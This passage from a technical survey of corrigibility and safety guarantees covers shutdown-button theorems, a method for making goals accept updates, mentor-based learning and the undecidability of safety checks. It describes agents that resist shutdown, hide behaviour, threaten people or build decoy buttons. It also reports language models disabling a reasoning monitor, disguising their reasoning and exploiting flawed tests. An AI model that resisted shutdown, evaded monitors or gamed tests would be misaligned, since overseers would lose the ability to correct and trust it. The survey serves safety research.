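Orseau and Armstrong also proved a theorem for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They used Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which follows the first model that fits its history and occasionally explores at random. With two modifications, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, in which its average shortfall goes to zero. The probability that an interruption takes effect at step t is

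1 − 1/log(t + 1)

The main modification is more frequent exploration. At step t, the original agent starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, while the modified agent does so with probability roughly proportional to 1/√t. Interruptions can spoil a burst, and the chance that a burst of a given length avoids them shrinks over time, but slowly enough that infinitely many bursts are still uninterrupted. These bursts eventually rule out any model that keeps leading to bad decisions.

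The formula gives the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. About 14 per cent of interruptions would still fail after a thousand steps, and about 7 per cent after a million. With the original rate of exploration, the formula would be 1 − 1/log(log t), and about 38 per cent would fail after a million steps.

An idle agent fails this test because the definition requires an agent to become nearly optimal in every environment of the class. But the definition allows any interruption policy, including one that leads into a trap, where even an idle agent does as well as possible.

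The theorem covers only part of corrigibility, even though it applies to a wide class of environments. It assumes that the reward function is correct and that the interruption mechanism operates outside the agent's control. It does not require the agent to repair the mechanism, tell the truth or create only corrigible agents. Because the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, it also has no reason to prepare for an interruption it knows about. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution.

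### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The definitions so far concern the agent, but a shutdown button is useful only if someone presses it at the right time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define *shutdown instructability* for an agent together with a person. In Nayebi's restatement, it has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to shut down whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
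- Caution: the expected value of immediate shutdown is not negative.

If all three hold, the person's expected benefit is at least zero. Carey and Everitt also proved that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy.

Nayebi gives an example of what can happen when the person overseeing an assistant is not vigilant. An action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the person approves everything. The assistant waits for approval, tells the truth and obeys, and the result is −2. An assistant can also produce a benefit without being corrigible, for example by disabling its off switch and then doing something useful. Neither corrigibility nor benefit therefore guarantees the other without added assumptions about the person.

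The definition applies to a specific decision problem and person rather than to every environment. The same agent may be shutdown instructable with an attentive supervisor but not with a distracted one. An idle agent satisfies the definition if inactivity and shutdown are both harmless, because the person never needs to stop it and the benefit is zero. The definition ensures that the person does not lose on average, but not that the agent is useful.

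### Preferences that lead to interference

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines which agents would interfere with their shutdown button and does not propose a particular agent. Its three theorems cover every agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, whether or not a reward function represents those preferences.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. Then the three options are worth:

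- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- prevent a press: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- cause a press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

The agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed. If it preferred shutdown, it would try to get the button pressed. The same conclusion follows from the theorem's six conditions, without numerical values. These conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it does not mind interfering with the button in itself.

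An agent avoids this result if it has no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that this is rare for a useful agent. Thornley imagines an agent whose goal is to discover facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and for each shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose its preferences are also transitive and *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or regards them as equally good. If it is indifferent between 3 facts early and 3 facts late, it must prefer 4 facts late to 3 facts early. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them.

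According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. For example, a useful agent should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If its preferences meet the conditions and it is indifferent to an extra step without discoveries, it will also give up discovering 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering those 101.

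An idle agent that is indifferent to everything has no reason to touch the button, so it passes easily. The conflict arises because Thornley also requires the agent to be useful, which means telling better results from worse ones and having some patience. These theorems show that interference happens in certain situations, though not in every environment, and that the qualities that make an agent useful create many such situations.

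Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate one of the conditions, but Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, threaten people or build a decoy button. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

Another proposal, from Armstrong, is to vary the compensation so that the agent is always indifferent to the button, like the bonus of 2 in the three-room example. This makes the agent's preferences depend on which options are available. Thornley sees some promise in this approach, although Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents can still fail to be shutdownable.

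Thornley has also explored giving up completeness, so that an agent could have no preference between early and late shutdown even if the later one comes with an extra fact. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that a later version of this idea can reduce performance and can make the agent treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

### Goals that accept updates

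Hudson's paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it will survive future updates never changes which actions are best. This must hold in every state where the agent has the goal, whichever of those states the guarantee covers. The definition concerns only updates that arrive through designated channels, and it counts shutdown as one kind of update.

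The conversion first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without losing anything, so it has no reason to use time or resources to prevent them. The designer then replaces the original goal with one that gives each action the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent gets this value whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The new goal is myopic, so the agent optimizes only the score of its next action, although that score includes predicted later results.

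Suppose a robot can reach a target worth 10, but on the direct route it has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a shutdown signal. It can first detour to press a button that blocks the signals, but the detour lowers the value by 1. The table uses a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
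| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down. If designers kept that goal but forbade refusal, the robot would take the detour. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

This also removes the incentive to provoke a correction, because the agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives. The new reward avoids the three-room argument because it is calculated from each environment's dynamics instead of being a fixed ranking of outcomes.

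However, the method does not produce strict corrigibility in the three rooms. Only the final room matters there, and the agent could reach the same room by refusing the correction, so disabling the correction and leaving it alone have equal value. Hudson acknowledges that the method does not discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so loses no value, and recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel loses at least a little.

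Hudson proved that the conversion does not reduce performance before the first update signal, and that no other corrigible goal does better as measured by the original goal. The theorem covers goals that place no value on which goal the agent has. It also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. An extension penalises creating agents that would not accept updates, but the designer must already know which actions create them.

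The definition alone allows an idle agent. A constant goal is corrigible because it gives every action the same reward, so all actions are best with or without the guarantee. The performance theorem excludes this solution when the original goal is useful, since the converted agent does the same work as before until someone asks it to change.

Corrigibility does not guarantee that people can stop an action halfway. Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if the possibility of such an interruption also never changes which actions are best. The converted goals have this property. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, the reward under any interruptible goal must depend only on the current state and action, not on what happens afterwards.

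Hudson tested the method in two small grid environments. In the first, the agent had to reach a target while accepting shutdown signals from the designated channel and disabling those from another. The converted goal usually produced this behaviour, while standard training, rewards for accepting updates and forced acceptance almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they picked. A large reward for updates worked about as well as the converted goal overall, but it often led the agent to ignore nearby fruit and seek out an update.

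Another experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the instructions said only to pass the tests and that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 per cent of cases. When the instructions described the converted goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

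The models still cheated on about 92 per cent of the tasks, because the conversion changed how they responded to shutdown but not their aim of passing the tests. Hudson warns that even an agent that accepts every update may do significant damage before anyone can request one.

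## Safety in every environment: impossible guarantees and workable ones

A corrigible agent can still do harm before anyone corrects it, so designers also want a guarantee that it never causes a certain kind of harm. No policy can give this guarantee across all computable environments. Weaker guarantees are possible, but most require help from a person or an explicit description of the world.

### A harmful environment for every policy

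No deterministic policy is harmless in every computable environment. For any harm, such as a fire, and any policy whose first action is *a*, there is an environment where a fire starts at once if the first action is *a* and never starts otherwise. The policy causes a fire in that environment, which is computable because its program only has to store one action.

An agent that does nothing fails too. In the formal framework, doing nothing is one of the available actions, so there is an environment where a fire starts exactly when the agent does nothing at the first step. A real example is a controller that must switch on a cooling pump. Any policy with a different first action avoids the fire, so the result doesn't depend on environments where a fire starts whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal uses the same kind of environment, with rewards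 instead of a fire.

Acting at random does not help much. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons at each step, and one of them starts a fire. For any policy, there is an environment where the dangerous button is always the one the policy is more likely to press. The policy then has at most a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding a fire at each step, and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten steps. An agent that knew the environment could avoid every fire.

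A workable guarantee therefore has to be weaker. It can cover a smaller class of environments, count only the harm that some baseline policy would have avoided, or allow a small probability of harm. The last option is not enough by itself, because a fire is almost certain in the button example.

### Comparing the agent with a person

The simplest baseline is doing nothing. A fire then counts against the agent only if it would not have happened had the agent stayed idle. Only an idle agent passes this test in all computable environments. If a policy ever acts, there is an environment where nothing bad happens before that action, and where the action starts a fire but continued inaction does not. By the same argument, a policy that never does worse than a given deterministic baseline in any environment has to act exactly as that baseline would.

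A person who knows the job is a more useful baseline, but the agent does not know in advance what the person would do. If it asks before every action, it will never do worse than the person, but it will save the person no work. Researchers therefore also require that the share of steps at which the agent asks for help go to zero over time.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can meet both requirements. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe that the agent never observes, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. If each step is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. The total extra risk compared with the mentor therefore has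 to go to zero, not just the average risk per step.

They assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If it copies the mentor's action from another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, with a constant of 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the chance falls by at most 0.002.

Even with this assumption, they proved that an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, such as a finite list of rules. It then mostly relies on an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

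*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow their own paths. The agent's regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own. An agent in a trap keeps accumulating regret if the mentor would have avoided the trap, whereas it counts as successful under asymptotic optimality. Under similar assumptions, average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero, even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

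The guarantee becomes weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the limit on average regret after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. After a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 for n = 1 but 0.53 for n = 10. Reaching 0.03 for n = 10 would take about 10^33 steps. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because an agent that matches a careless mentor is no safer than the mentor.

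### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid harms that its designers cannot describe in advance. Like AIXI, the agent gives each model of the world a weight and updates the weights as it learns. It keeps only the highest-weighted models, just enough for their combined weight to exceed a fraction β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value among them.

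Suppose an agent with three models can open either of two doors:

| Model | Weight | Value of the left door | Value of the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

A Bayesian agent opens the right door, which has an expected value of 0.76. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 does the same, because models A and B have a combined weight of 0.97 and the right door is worth at least 0.6 under both. With β = 0.98, the agent also has to consider model C, so it opens the left door.

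Pessimism alone would stop the agent from learning, so the agent sometimes defers to a mentor, who acts in its place. At each step, it draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random according to its current beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. For example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent defers at the first step. For every action, it still considers an environment where that action ruins everything, so every action has a worst-case value of 0.

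Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With high probability, the agent never causes such an event for the first time in its whole life, though the mentor may. The probability that the agent does so is at most

(1 − β) / w

Here, w is the prior weight of an environment identical to the true one, except that the reward is 0 forever once the event has happened.

The proof compares the true environment with the altered one. They predict the same observations until the event happens, so the agent's experience before then cannot favour one over the other. As long as the altered environment is among the top models, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or defers. The argument fails only if the altered environment loses so much weight that it drops out of the top models, which is unlikely if β is close enough to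 1. The chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of the initial value before the event happens is at most 1 per cent.

With a dogmatic prior, a similar punishing environment keeps AIXI from ever trying anything new. Here, however, if the mentor causes the event and the rewards continue, the agent rules out the punishing environment and may then cause the event itself.

The theorem requires that the agent's models include the true environment, that the true rewards never fall below some positive number, and that a program with limited time or memory can recognise the event from the history. The designers don't have to write this program or know what the event is. If they trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe that has never happened before, the agent probably won't cause it either.

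The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, because this would raise the weight of the true environment. The theorem also covers new events that would be beneficial, so the agent leaves those to the mentor as well.

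In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. It can even do better if, for example, the mentor flips a coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, because the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But nobody can run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations would take too long, and there is no limit on how long the agent may take to match the mentor. Like asymptotic optimality, the comparison leaves out earlier losses, so protection against traps has to come from the theorem about new events.

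Cohen and colleagues proposed another agent, Mentee, in response to their theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more. It too matches the mentor's performance in the limit. In a small simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

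### Learning from an adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can approach the best achievable value despite traps, even if its adviser is mediocre. The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with at least some small probability, such as 10 per cent.

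The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. As in Thompson sampling, it draws a hypothesis and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the adviser and observes the result.

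Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward each time and the other leads into a trap, but the agent does not know which is which. If it samples the hypothesis that button *a* is safe, it would choose *a*. But the adviser would never press *a* if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates the choice to the adviser. The adviser presses *a*, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent can press *a* by itself from then on.

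Delegation takes longer if the adviser rarely chooses the best action. Suppose the agent draws a hypothesis under which a certain action is best and the adviser takes it 10 per cent of the time. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the adviser never takes the action in 44 delegated steps is about 1 per cent. So either the adviser takes the action, which shows that it is safe, or its absence casts doubt on the hypothesis.

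On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegated steps grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10, while the agent delegates about 10 times as often. Patience helps here, unlike in the final choice between two doors, because delegated steps take up a shrinking share of the agent's life.

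The algorithm discards hypotheses that become too improbable, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and entering a trap. It also works only for a discount factor chosen in advance and for finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The upper bound on its regret is more than 30 times higher with a hundred hypotheses than with ten. Plaut and colleagues' agents don't need a finite list of environments, but they aim only to match their mentor, even if that mentor is mediocre.

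### Why no checker works for every agent

Nayebi proved that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. This limits attempts to check whether a finished agent is safe instead of designing it to be safe.

The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for all programs. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P step by step, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its off switch if P finishes. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

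For example, P might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and finish when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The agent is then safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. This argument doesn't depend on the environment, which can be empty. The difficulty comes from the variety of agents and the unlimited time. A checker that keeps simulating an agent will eventually find any violation, but finding none so far doesn't rule out a later one.

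A finite horizon removes this difficulty. If the checker only has to cover the first H steps, and the agent and environment complete each step in finite time, there are finitely many histories to examine. For the agent that runs P, the checker only needs to determine whether P finishes within H steps. But an exhaustive check quickly becomes impractical as H grows. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and more than 10^30 after 100.

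Nayebi therefore proposes to run the agent many times and estimate how often it violates corrigibility within the horizon. This is fast, but it proves less than the theorem states. The theorem defines an agent as safe if its probability of violating corrigibility is zero, but the test in the proof accepts any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25 per cent. A stricter threshold would help, but sampling can still miss rare violations. After 1,000 runs without a violation, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

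In a later version of the paper, Nayebi lists three practical responses to the impossibility: allowing only agents from a class that a program can check, accepting statistical guarantees, and combining layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi prefers the last two, because developers rarely restrict what their systems can compute.

### Finite machines and programs that change themselves

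Real computers are finite, and Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that restricting AI systems to finite machines that always halt would make their alignment decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this works for one fixed finite system but not for all finite systems at once. The reply relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. If a program halts, its complete run is a finite record, so asking whether any finite configuration, however large, contains such a record amounts to asking whether the program ever halts.

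Even a single finite system can be too large to check. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A program could in principle work out the right move in each, but no computer could finish the task.

The paper's main addition is a result about systems that rewrite their own programs. If a modification rule turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, then under a few technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule's next step will preserve that program's safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Supervision by a second AI system does not remove the problem if the supervisor also modifies itself, because its reliability is then equally undecidable.

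A system can have a lasting certificate of safety even if its behaviour keeps changing. Suppose a chess program rewrites itself every night, but a fixed filter that it cannot alter blocks all illegal moves. One can prove once and for all that the program will never make an illegal move, however its play changes. The theorem therefore does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting modifications can take a system outside the theorem's scope, but regards this as giving up some of the system's generality.

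Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right answer for all agents. Someone can still prove that a particular agent is safe, just as people can prove that a particular program finishes even though the halting problem is undecidable. Designers can also choose to build only agents whose safety they know how to prove. Gumbau Mezquita likewise says that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question, which no general theorem can answer.

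### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such proofs. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof covers every environment the model allows, rather than every computable one.

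Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The model states that the robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and always stops within half a second, and that people move at up to 2 metres per second. While the robot is stopping, the gap between it and a person can shrink by at most

(1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres

If the robot starts to brake whenever someone comes within 2 metres, it will have stopped before any contact. This holds for every path people might take, so nobody has to predict where they will go.

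The main objection is that such a guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If someone cycles through the warehouse at 6 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 3.5 metres while the robot brakes. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to this warehouse. Models of the whole world, including how people will respond to an AI system, are much harder to get right than a speed limit.

One reply is that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as reality is among the possibilities it allows. The designers could allow for people moving at up to 7 metres per second if they made the robot brake for anyone within a little over 4 metres. This covers the cyclist, but in a busy warehouse the robot would hardly move. The more possibilities a model allows, the fewer useful policies are safe in all of them, and if it allows every computable environment, none are. Stating the model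 at least lets other people examine its assumptions and test them separately from the robot.

Even if the model is right, requiring a proof can rule out safe actions. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that must prove each action safe cannot take one whose proof is too long for the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach also includes checks during operation, as well as proofs completed beforehand. A monitor could compare what the robot observes with what the model allows. If it detected someone approaching at 6 metres per second from 20 metres away, it could stop the robot in time, even though the model had ruled out such an approach. Stopping is sensible in a warehouse but could cause an accident on a railway crossing, so the designers still have to know something about the environments in which their model might fail.
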